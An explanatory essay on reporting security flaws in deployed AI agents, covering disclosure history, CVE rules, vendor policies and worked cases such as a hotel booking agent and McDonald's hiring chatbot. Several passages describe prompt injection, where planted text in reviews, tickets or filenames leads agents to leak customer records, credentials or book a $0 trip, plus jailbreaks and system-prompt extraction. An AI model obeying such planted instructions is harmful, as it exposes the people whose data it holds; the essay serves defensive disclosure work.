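# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI agents that companies have deployed

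## How software flaws are reported, and who stands behind a deployed agent

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw in software to the people who can fix it and, in most cases, telling the public afterwards. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, stated or unstated. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of such flaws since 1988.

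Companies now use AI agents on their websites and in their offices. A deployed agent is an AI system in live use that reads outside content and can take actions, such as looking up a customer's records or sending email. The deployer is the company that runs the agent for its own customers, staff or code. Outside researchers find flaws in these agents that leak data or let an attacker steer them. The researchers must then decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and whether to name the company. People in software security have argued over these questions for more than thirty years.

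### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In the late 1980s researchers discussed flaws mostly in closed circles. Zardoz, a mailing list that dates from 1989, was open only to a select group, and even there, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, wary members only hinted at new bugs. Bruce Schneier, a security writer who favours publication, recalled in *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007) that vendors, the companies that make the software, ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the researcher with legal action. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, vendors dismissed it as "theoretical". Schneier argues that a flaw hurts a software company's users far more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem.

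Full disclosure is the publication of everything known about a flaw. Scott Chasin opened the mailing list Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 to anyone who wanted to discuss security holes. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, contrasts the list with CERT's advisories of the time, which were public notices that told users of a flaw and what to do about it. An intermediary handled each report to CERT, sometimes removed information, and issued a vague advisory. Bugtraq was unmoderated until June 1995. Publicity did not always bring quick results. In March 1997 the developer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exploited weak password protection in Microsoft's Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that there was any security flaw. Bill Gates did not declare security the company's highest priority until 2002, after years of similar embarrassments.

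Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, gave the fullest defence of the Bugtraq approach. Rauch argued that the honest reporter is often not the first to find a flaw, and that attackers may hold an exploit (software that makes use of the flaw) for months or years before the vendor hears of it. Flaws reported in confidence had also repeatedly become public before a patch was released. Open discussion had taught programmers to avoid whole types of error, such as the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold. Critics answered, with some reason, that publication helped attackers and that overworked administrators could not keep up. David Litchfield, who demonstrated an attack on a database server at a 2002 conference, later realised that his sample code might have been used as a template for the Slammer worm, which hit 75,000 victims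 within minutes.

Neither camp could settle the debate with data. Rauch, a founder of the company that hosted Bugtraq, conceded that it was hard to know what harm a published flaw would have done had it stayed secret. CERT/CC notes in *Disclosure Choices* that data on the results of secrecy are scarce because the flaws are hidden.

Under the resulting compromise, which its supporters called "responsible disclosure", a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately, allows time for a patch, and publishes afterwards. This was a smaller concession than the quarrel suggested, since Bugtraq's organisers already encouraged people to notify vendors before posting. Schneier thought the arrangement worked only because vendors still faced the threat of full publication. The name was disputed because vendors thought it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while researchers thought it irresponsible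 to leave a flaw unpatched. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", the word CERT/CC also prefers. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. Microsoft's version set no deadline and accepted early publication only where attacks were already under way. Microsoft argued that exploitation becomes much more likely once details are public, citing ten years of experience but no figures.

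The practice also has an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014. ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), in 2024. Following the standard is voluntary, and its drafters accept that no single process can fit every case. It requires a vendor's published policy to include only a preferred means of contact. A disclosure timeline and legal terms are optional.

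### An ordinary report, step by step

Suppose a researcher discovers that a payroll program lets any employee see everyone else's payslips. The researcher first looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, its published rules for receiving reports of flaws. The policy may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A law can offer the same protection. If the vendor also pays for valid reports under set conditions, it has a bug bounty. Pressure for payment grew in 2009, when three researchers took the slogan "No More Free Bugs" to a security conference. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run bounty programmes for other companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, lists Anthropic's form under HackerOne and one of OpenAI's under Bugcrowd.

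The researcher's report has to describe the flaw well enough for the vendor to reproduce it. The vendor's analysts check the report, acknowledge it and estimate when a patch will be ready, and the two sides agree to publish on the same day. Until then, those who know of the flaw keep it private under an embargo. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more parties it covers. The researcher may test the patch during the embargo, and near its end the two sides exchange draft advisories.

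Reports often run into problems. The vendor may not answer or may deny that the flaw exists, or several vendors may share the faulty code. The researcher can then turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between researchers and companies. One coordinator, CERT/CC, can sometimes test a disputed flaw itself.

The flaw usually receives a number before publication. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry for one vulnerability, which may affect several products that share the same code. Its unique number shows that the vendor's notice, the researcher's blog post and a customer's scanning tool all refer to the same vulnerability. The catalogue opened in 1999 with 321 records, according to *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* by MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that devised the catalogue. Organisations authorised to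 assign the numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts 510 of them in 42 countries. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). If the payroll company is a CNA, it assigns the number; otherwise, either side can ask the CVE Program for one.

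On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and both sides publish their advisories. The CVE record goes public soon afterwards. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue, may then add a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 in which 9.0 and above counts as critical. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS does not measure risk, so a company cannot tell from a high score how likely an attack on its own systems is. The score also depends on how much the vendor reveals. If the vendor gives no details, NVD staff assume the worst and enter 10.0.

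Every company that runs the payroll program must still install the patch. CERT/CC distinguishes between a product, which is the program as the vendor releases it, and an instance, which is one copy running in one place. An instance can be unsafe even when the product is sound, for example because someone has set its permissions wrongly. Coordinated disclosure developed around products. A researcher who finds a flawed instance, such as a badly configured website, often reports it directly to the company that runs it. That company can fix the flaw immediately, and the public hears about such flaws less often than about flaws in products.

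### The layers of a deployed agent

A deployed agent is an instance too, but several companies contribute to it. For example, an online shop might have an agent that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and emails them confirmations. The agent depends on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model provider supplies the model and usually runs it on its own computers. The vendor makes the agent product or platform, the software that keeps track of the conversation, passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model selects. Tool servers are software that gives the agent access to outside data or functions, in this case the order database and the email system. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections. The shop, as the deployer, writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions and supplies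 its data.

A customer's question about where a parcel is can involve all of these. The platform combines the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to look up the order. The platform forwards this request to the tool server, which queries the database with the access rights the shop has granted. The platform then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer for the customer instead of another request.

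| Layer | Who can change it | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model provider | Further training, a new version, filters on what goes in and out |
| Agent platform | Vendor | Checks before an action, a requirement that a person approve it |
| Tool server | Whoever maintains it: the vendor, the deployer or a third party | Stricter access checks, fewer functions |
| Instructions, permissions and data | Deployer | Narrower permissions, removal of a data source, switching the agent off |

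One company may appear in several rows. A model provider that sells a finished agent is also its vendor, and a firm that builds an agent around a downloadable model can change almost everything itself. A single model may also underlie many products. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people use through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version and how it was accessed. Most reporting forms ask for the model's name and leave the other details to free text, if they provide for them at all.

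### Prompt injection

Some flaws in agents are ordinary software flaws. For example, a tool server may fail to check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, and a programmer can add the check. Prompt injection is harder to deal with. An attacker places text in something the agent reads, such as a product review, support request, email or web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker does not need to break into anything. The agent acts with whatever permissions its deployer has given it, so if it can open customer records and send email, it may send the records to a stranger.

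The cause is that a language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence, and any part of that sequence can influence the output. Older software had a comparable weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a command in the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, because the database's code then ensures that the visitor's text never runs. Language models have no equally firm boundary. Platforms can label which passages come from the deployer and which from outside, and providers train their models to give the deployer's instructions priority. But the training produces only a tendency to do so, which is stronger in some models than in others.

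Defences therefore lower the danger without removing it. Providers train models on known attacks, and vendors add filters that scan incoming text for planted instructions. Either can miss wording that nobody foresaw, and attackers can keep trying new versions. Limits on what the agent can do are more reliable because ordinary code enforces them. An agent with no means of sending email cannot leak records that way, whatever it has read. Some platforms also keep outside text away from the component that chooses actions, or hold back risky actions until a person approves them. These restrictions make agents less useful, since companies want them largely to read outside material and act on it without constant supervision. A deployer can use such restrictions to rule out particular harms, but nobody has found a way to make a general-purpose agent ignore every hostile instruction in what it reads.

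### What ordinary disclosure takes for granted

A single party was responsible for the payroll flaw, the vendor could reproduce it, and a patch fixed it. The missing check in the shop's tool server fits that pattern about as well, but prompt injection does not.

CERT/CC starts from the premise that the vendor is usually the party best able to correct a flaw at its source. It had already met an exception when it published a note on machine-learning classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard method. An attacker could cause any of them to misclassify inputs, and it was unclear who should receive the report. The method's inventors had not deployed it in anyone's product, and outsiders could not easily tell which products relied on it. The shop's agent presents a different difficulty, because several parties could address the flaw. If a planted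 review causes the agent to leak order records, the model provider could train the model to resist such text, the vendor could require approval before the agent sends anything, and the shop could remove the agent's access to the records.

Reproducing the fault is also harder with an agent, and one failed attempt is little evidence that the report is wrong. The payroll company confirms the report it received by repeating the steps and seeing the same payslips. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same planted text may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The provider may also have replaced the model, or the shop may have edited the agent's instructions, between the report and the test.

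A patch for an agent is often easier to distribute than one for ordinary software, because a company that hosts its own service can update every customer at once. However, a filter that blocks the reported text may let through the same request in other words, and a new model version or an additional tool can reopen a route that the patch had closed.

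## What counts as a vulnerability in a deployed agent

A company that receives a report about its agent first has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. If the company decides it is not, the security team may close the report without a fix, a payment or a CVE record. The payroll flaw was clearly a vulnerability, but other cases are harder to classify. An agent can cost a customer money without any attacker being involved, and an attacker can misuse an agent even if no programmer has made a mistake.

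### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

Longpre and colleagues give a table defining the four words that reporting forms use most. The examples here apply these definitions to the online shop's agent.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system | The agent follows instructions in product reviews, or misstates delivery times |
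| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a safety engineer's word) | The agent misstates delivery times, and nobody has yet relied on them |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a security professional's word, for threats to software) | A planted review could make the agent email order records to a stranger |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A stranger has received the records |

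"Flaw" is the broadest term because it requires neither malice nor any harm so far. The definitions of hazard and vulnerability differ only in who uses the word, so they aren't enough to classify a report. FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, therefore includes two yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, and whether someone with bad intent could exploit it. A flaw that hasn't caused harm yet is a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it and a hazard if not. Once the flaw has caused harm, the report concerns an incident, and specifically a security incident if an attacker could exploit the flaw.

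The CVE Program uses a narrower definition, in rules that took effect on 25 August 2026. A vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, and it must damage confidentiality (who can see data), integrity (whether data and actions are correct) or availability (whether the system works). The organisations that assign CVE numbers should not count behaviour without a security impact. Many flaws in the wider sense therefore do not belong in the CVE catalogue, even if they cost customers a lot of money.

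### Faults in the model, the product and the set-up

A fault in the model affects every product that uses it. For example, the model may readily obey commands in a document that someone has asked it to summarise. A fault in the vendor's product lies in the software around the model, which might mix up two customers' conversations, and it affects every company that runs the product. A fault in the deployer's set-up exists only in that company's copy. For example, the shop may have let its agent read all orders when it needed only those of the customer in the conversation.

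A researcher can often tell these apart by looking for the same behaviour elsewhere. If it appears in unrelated products that use the same model, the model is the likely source. If it appears in a fresh installation with the default settings, the product is at fault. More than one layer may still be responsible, as with the planted review that makes the agent leak order records.

The CVE rules use default settings to separate the product from its set-up. Insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities, especially when they behave in ways users would not expect, but well-documented changes by an authorised user should not. For example, if the platform gives every new agent access to all orders, the vendor's product has a vulnerability. But if the shop's manager turned that access on despite a clear warning, the problem is the shop's and is unlikely to appear in the CVE catalogue.

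Specialists tend to place most faults outside the model. In October 2025, the CVE Board's AI working group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models, though the minutes include no count (CVE Board, 2025). The group was drafting guidance on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE numbers. NVIDIA argues that CVEs usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it publishes models itself, but the argument may still be correct.

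Prompt injection fits the scheme badly. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the underlying errors that cause vulnerabilities, has an entry that attributes it to the application, which fails to neutralise outside text when it assembles the prompt. But according to the same entry, the root cause may be a different weakness when the text comes from an untrustworthy third party, as with the planted product review, or when the attack is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to break its safety rules.

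### Four hard cases

Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that refunds are available for 90 days when the limit is 30. This is a flaw, because the shop expects its agent to state the rules correctly, and it becomes an incident when a customer relies on the answer and loses money. It is not a vulnerability under the CVE rules, because nobody has gained access to anything. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, which its security staff use to rate reports, has a separate list for harmful content, but the entry for false information covers only content created to deceive or manipulate the public, so it excludes an unintentional error about refunds. The model may have generated a false rule, the platform may have retrieved the wrong document, or the shop may have left an old policy in its data.

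If an outsider can plant the false rule so that other customers receive it, the agent has a vulnerability. The outsider then controls what the shop tells its customers, which is a loss of integrity.

**An agent that reveals its instructions.** Many people have persuaded a chatbot to print its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Microsoft states in its guide that extracting them is not a vulnerability, and its bounty terms for AI products exclude such reports. This is sensible because the model uses those instructions in every conversation and cannot reliably keep them secret, so a careful deployer writes them assuming that customers will read them. If the prompt contains a database password, the leak is serious, but the fault lies in the deployer's set-up, and the deployer must remove the password from the prompt and change it.

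Every definition of a vulnerability covers an agent that leaks another customer's record. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data without that user doing anything, and one step lower, as important, if the user must first click on something. The hard part is finding which layer is at fault. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, demonstrates a prompt injection against an agent made with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents without writing code. The agent disclosed credit-card data and booked a trip for $0. Whoever builds such an agent chooses what it can read and change. Microsoft can improve the tool, but the company that built the agent still has to narrow its permissions.

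Some vulnerabilities in an AI platform are ordinary web flaws. If an outsider can open the platform's administration page without a password, the language model plays no part in the flaw, and a normal patch fixes it. Other conventional flaws arise from the handling of model files. The CVE Board's working group names deserialisation bugs, in which a program that loads a file can end up running an attacker's code. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and puts the AI supply chain in its own category, separate from attacks on a model's behaviour and from flaws unrelated to AI. A researcher who finds an open administration page has good reason to report it as an ordinary web flaw, because some companies refuse reports about their AI systems and the label "AI vulnerability" could put it out of scope.

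### What AI vendors accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how companies make these distinctions in their published policies. Many firms advertise AI that their products barely use, so the researchers took company names from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market-research company, and had 264 companies after merging duplicates. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website's security contact), on three bounty platforms and through web searches, and then checked the company's own site.

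The researchers collected policies from 168 of the 264 companies. They found no disclosure channel for the other 96 (36%), not even an email address for security reports. They allow that they may have missed some channels, but an outsider with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. Of all 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% had a policy that offered no payment. The other 21 companies with a channel gave only a contact address.

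Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages, each with one idea, and labelled every passage by topic. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen passages. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher then labelled the other 322 passages alone, so agreement on those was not measured.

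The study sorts the companies into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 explain in detail which AI reports they want (Google, Microsoft, Anthropic); 29 add AI to their existing lists (Amazon, Apple); 8 send AI issues to a separate channel without reward (OpenAI, GitHub) |
| Silent | 115 | 66 have a policy of their own that never mentions AI; 49 use a bounty platform whose form offers AI categories, with no word on whether the company accepts them |
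| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel; 7 refuse AI reports outright |

A company may fix an AI vulnerability even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had such a policy but still patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code. A researcher could not have known from the policy that it would. Model providers were the most explicit group, as 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no reporting channel. Among vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel.

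The study's acceptance rates are shares of mentions, not of the 264 companies. The researchers counted 140 mentions of particular AI flaws across the policies and recorded whether each put the flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | Mentions that accept it | All mentions | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to others' data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
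| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives a rate of 17% for hallucination, but its count of one in seven works out to 14%. One passage gives 42% for harmful output, but the counts work out to 45%. There are so few mentions that some rates would move by several points if one company changed its policy. The 71% rate for prompt injection is based on ten acceptances, so at most 4% of the 264 companies promised in writing to accept such reports.

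Companies that mentioned AI also had fuller policies. Their policies included some form of safe harbour in 67% of cases, compared with 18% for the other companies, and set out what response a reporter could expect in 65%, compared with 31%. Thirty-three bounty programmes published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

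Piao and colleagues also traced 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. The researchers date the first acceptance of prompt injection, by the software company Asana, to 2020, but that date is doubtful because the term dates from 2022. They conclude that policies lagged behind research and real incidents, but acknowledge that companies may have been accepting AI reports under general rules all along.

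The policies also cover different problems from those that reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of roughly 320 public incidents involving the companies with AI rules, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it probably overstates the share of misinformation and misses flaws that companies fixed quietly.

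Some of the study's classifications are already out of date. It had placed OpenAI among the companies with an unpaid side channel, but in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injection by third parties and data theft, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Adobe, which was in the group with no separate prices for AI flaws, now has a bounty tier for them.

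A larger gap is that the sample leaves out companies that merely install a chatbot, which make up most deployers. We therefore can't infer from the 36% how many shops, clinics or insurers with an agent on their website have somewhere to send a report. Piao and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI had not adopted explicit rules for AI flaws, but they give no figures. The few consumer businesses in the sample have different policies. The travel site Priceline considers AI reports case by case and pays for flaws that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way", while the shopping site Skroutz excludes "our AI-chatbot agent".

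### Whether AI flaws are special

These policies reflect a disagreement about whether AI flaws need their own rules. People who think they don't judge a flaw only by its outcome. If it exposes users' data, the vendor should fix it and pay for the report, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Piao and colleagues find some support for this view in the policies' wording. When policies describe an AI flaw by the protection it breaks, such as control over who can see data, they accept it in 91% of mentions. They accept jailbreaks and harmful output much less often. The researchers compare these cases to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. They also infer that most of the 82% of vendors without AI-specific rules share the outcome view, but this inference is weak because 96 of those vendors had no policy at all.

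The outcome determines how serious a leak is, but what counts as a repair depends on whether the cause was SQL injection or prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can trick into using them. A company that treats a report of prompt injection as an ordinary injection bug may add a filter, close the case and remain exposed.

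Several vendors go further and do not count problems they cannot fix as vulnerabilities. Under OpenAI's policy in the study, model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google excluded jailbreaks partly because preventing them completely may be infeasible, and Meta excluded behaviour that testers cannot consistently reproduce. In all, five vendors cited poor reproducibility as a reason for exclusion, and seven said that the supposed attack was expected behaviour. The CVE rules give this position limited support. Under those rules, bypassing a detection method that is well known to be imperfect should not in itself count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A new phrasing that gets past a prompt-injection filter would therefore not receive a CVE number for that alone.

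But the argument goes too far if it also excuses the leak that follows. Security teams have long accepted reports of race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations happen to coincide. An attacker may need many attempts to trigger one, but needs to succeed only once. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory about a coding assistant, rates its flaw as medium and states that the method did not succeed every time. A flaw that is hard to fix can still be a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft Defends Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, calls the technique hard to mitigate and still handles it as a security vulnerability. David C, who doubts more than most that anyone can fix it, calls it a class of vulnerability throughout.

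The vendors' case is strongest for jailbreaks that affect only the person who typed them, which was another of Google's reasons for excluding them. Microsoft likewise pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The case is weakest for agents that hold other people's data, because much of the danger there comes from permissions, which ordinary code controls. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's review could not then open customer records, whatever the review contained. So if a report shows that the shop's agent keeps its access to all orders while it reads reviews, it describes a defect that the vendor or the shop can reproduce and correct.

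## Who should be told

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes disclosure as a loop in which people keep asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. The loop was short for the payroll flaw because the vendor could fix the program and its customers learned of the flaw along with the patch. A deployed agent may involve four companies, and the researcher can often identify only the deployer, whose name is on the website.

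### Four candidate rules

The simplest rule is to tell the deployer. It runs the agent, so it can switch the agent off within minutes, and it knows whose records the agent can reach. It may also be legally required to notify authorities of a leak, which it can't do until it knows about the leak. The rule fails when the fault is in the vendor's platform. The deployer can then only forward the report, and every other company on the platform stays exposed until someone at the vendor reads it. Companies whose main business is not software may also handle reports badly. Eurostar, for example, lost reports about its chatbot.

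A report to the vendor avoids that problem, since one repair to a hosted platform protects all its customers. But a vendor cannot repair a customer's settings, and it may consider them the customer's responsibility. The security company Zenity showed that a support ticket could make Cursor's coding agent disclose secret credentials. Cursor replied that the issue was known, that connections to tool servers were inherently risky, and that users should adjust their filter settings (Wagenseil, 2025, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*). If the researcher tells only the vendor, the people who have to change the settings never hear of the flaw. Some vendors are also hard to reach, as 36% of those that Piao and colleagues examined had no reporting channel.

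Prompt injection is the best argument for telling everyone who can fix part of a flaw, because several companies can each reduce the danger but none can remove it. An example from ordinary software also shows the risk of telling too few people. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, recounts the history of httpoxy, a flaw in web server software. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how far it affected similar products until 2016, after an exploit turned up in real use. That investigation produced 14 CVE numbers.

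The rule stops working when thousands of companies can each fix only a part. In 2021 researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a logging component in a great many programs. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and is fairly sure it missed some, according to its *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*. A single researcher could not have written to them all, and a flaw known to that many companies is unlikely to stay secret.

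A coordinator can take over that work, and FIRST recommends one for cases with several vendors. But a coordinator cannot change a deployer's settings. If a single deployer has given its agent too much access, reporting through CERT/CC adds a step while the agent keeps leaking records.

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, first notifies the organisation "best positioned to address" a flaw, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Mindgard may bring in a coordinator after at least three attempts at contact over 30 days or more. A researcher with evidence that customers' data is leaking has good reason to contact a coordinator sooner.

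Mindgard's phrase is still a better guide than any of the four rules, because under it the flaw determines who should be told. But it assumes that only one organisation needs to be told. The company that can repair the cause may need weeks, while another could stop the harm the same day. To choose the others, CERT/CC asks what each party would do with the knowledge. Those who write the patch need to know early because everyone else has to wait for them, while those who only install it can usually be told later.

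### A hotel chain's booking agent

Suppose a hotel chain has a booking agent on its website that answers guests' questions and changes the dates of bookings. The chain built the agent on a vendor's hosted platform, which 200 other companies also use. A small software firm maintains the tool server that connects the agent to the chain's reservation system, and 40 other hotel groups run their own copies of that server. A researcher makes two bookings under two accounts, tests the agent only on those bookings, and finds three flaws.

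**Excess permissions.** Guests only need the agent to change the dates of a booking, but it can also change the price, and a guest can persuade it to lower the rate. The test agent that booked Tenable a free trip had the same weakness, since its permission to update bookings included the price. The researcher opens a trial account with the hotel chain's vendor and finds that new agents cannot change prices by default. The chain therefore made the mistake, and only the chain gets the report. Its staff can withdraw the permission the same day and search past bookings for strange prices. The vendor has nothing to repair, so there is no reason to give it details of a customer's weakness. If the permission had been on by default, the vendor would also have needed the report, since its other customers would probably have the same flaw.

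**A platform fault.** The platform occasionally loads part of one person's conversation into another's. The researcher sees this happen between the two guest accounts and then between two trial agents unrelated to hotels. The researcher sends the vendor the full report first, because only the vendor can repair the platform. On the same day, the researcher sends the chain a shorter warning that strangers may be able to see guests' conversations and that the vendor has the details. The chain can then switch the agent off, or stop it from asking for passport numbers, without learning how to trigger the fault.

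The researcher leaves it to the vendor to tell the other 200 companies, because the vendor knows who they are and can repair the hosted platform for all of them at once. The vendor should tell them after the repair, so that they can check whether their customers' conversations leaked. If someone is already exploiting the fault, or the repair will take weeks, the companies need a warning immediately.

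This order gives the chain an advantage over other companies that face the same danger. CERT/CC raises the same problem with service providers, asking how to decide which ones should hear early, but offers no answer. The chain gets its early warning only because the researcher happened to test its agent, which may justify a head start of a few days but not several weeks.

**A tool-server fault.** The tool server returns a booking to any guest who supplies its reference number, without checking that the booking is theirs. The maintainer needs the full report to write a patch. The chain needs it the same day because it can disconnect the tool server immediately and will later have to install the patched version. If the vendor lists the tool server in its catalogue, the vendor should be told next so that it can suspend the listing.

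The 40 other hotel groups stay exposed until they install the patch, and the maintainer may not know who they are. A coordinator can help find them. The groups should learn the patch's release date in advance but get the technical details only when the patch is ready, because anyone who knows about the missing check can look for it in an unpatched copy. FIRST cites a precedent from OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software. On 28 April 2016, OpenSSL announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May, which gave users five days to prepare.

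| Flaw | Who gets the full report first | Who hears next | Who must not learn the details early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The hotel chain | Nobody | The vendor, the tool server's maintainer and the public |
| Platform fault | The vendor | The hotel chain, on the same day, without technical details | The vendor's 200 other customers, the tool server's maintainer and the public |
| Tool-server fault | The maintainer and the hotel chain | The vendor, if it lists the tool server; a coordinator, if the maintainer is silent or cannot find its users | The 40 other hotel groups and the public |

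The researcher should write three separate reports. A combined report would tell each company about flaws it cannot repair, and the chain might fix its permissions within a day and publish a notice while the other two flaws were still open. The model provider gets no report, because none of the repairs requires a change to the model. If the same model obeyed planted text in several unrelated products, that would be a separate flaw, and the researcher should report it to the provider first.

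### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

In June 2025 two researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, told a vendor and its deployer about a flaw at the same time. The deployer was McDonald's, whose restaurants recruit through a site called McHire. Applicants there chat with a bot named Olivia, which a company called Paradox.ai makes. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the site, according to the researchers' own account, ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (IDOR stands for insecure direct object reference, a fault that lets users reach records they have no right to see.)

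Both faults were ordinary web flaws in Paradox.ai's product. A test account had a password that anyone could guess, and an internal interface returned applicants' records without checking who was asking. Together the flaws exposed names, email addresses, phone numbers and chats. The researchers also tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia, but it failed because the bot seemed limited to preset replies.

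The researchers reported that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. That figure matches the record number of their own test application, about 64,185,742, so it is best read as a count of records an intruder could have requested, not of people, since one person may have applied several times. McDonald's said that the researchers had viewed only five records, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Some headlines named only the deployer, such as *McDonald's job app exposes data of 64 Million applicants* (Paganini, 2025).

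The researchers found no public contact for disclosures and resorted to emailing "random people". Their timeline is short:

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025, 5:46 pm | The researchers tell Paradox.ai and McDonald's |
| 30 June, 6:24 pm | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details |
| 30 June, 7:31 pm | The guessable password no longer works |
| 1 July, 9:44 pm | The researchers ask about progress |
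| 1 July, 10:18 pm | Paradox.ai confirms that it has resolved the issues |

McDonald's later said that it had ordered Paradox.ai to act immediately and that the problem was resolved the same day. The researchers' timeline supports this claim for the password. They don't say when the interface was repaired, only that Paradox.ai confirmed the repair the following evening.

A report to the vendor alone might not have reached the right people, since Paradox.ai had published no address for such reports. McDonald's could not repair the product, but it was a customer that Paradox.ai could hardly ignore. The timeline doesn't show whether pressure from McDonald's sped up the repair, because Paradox.ai received the report at the same time. Telling both still had little downside, since only one more company learned of the vulnerability and its applicants were the people at risk.

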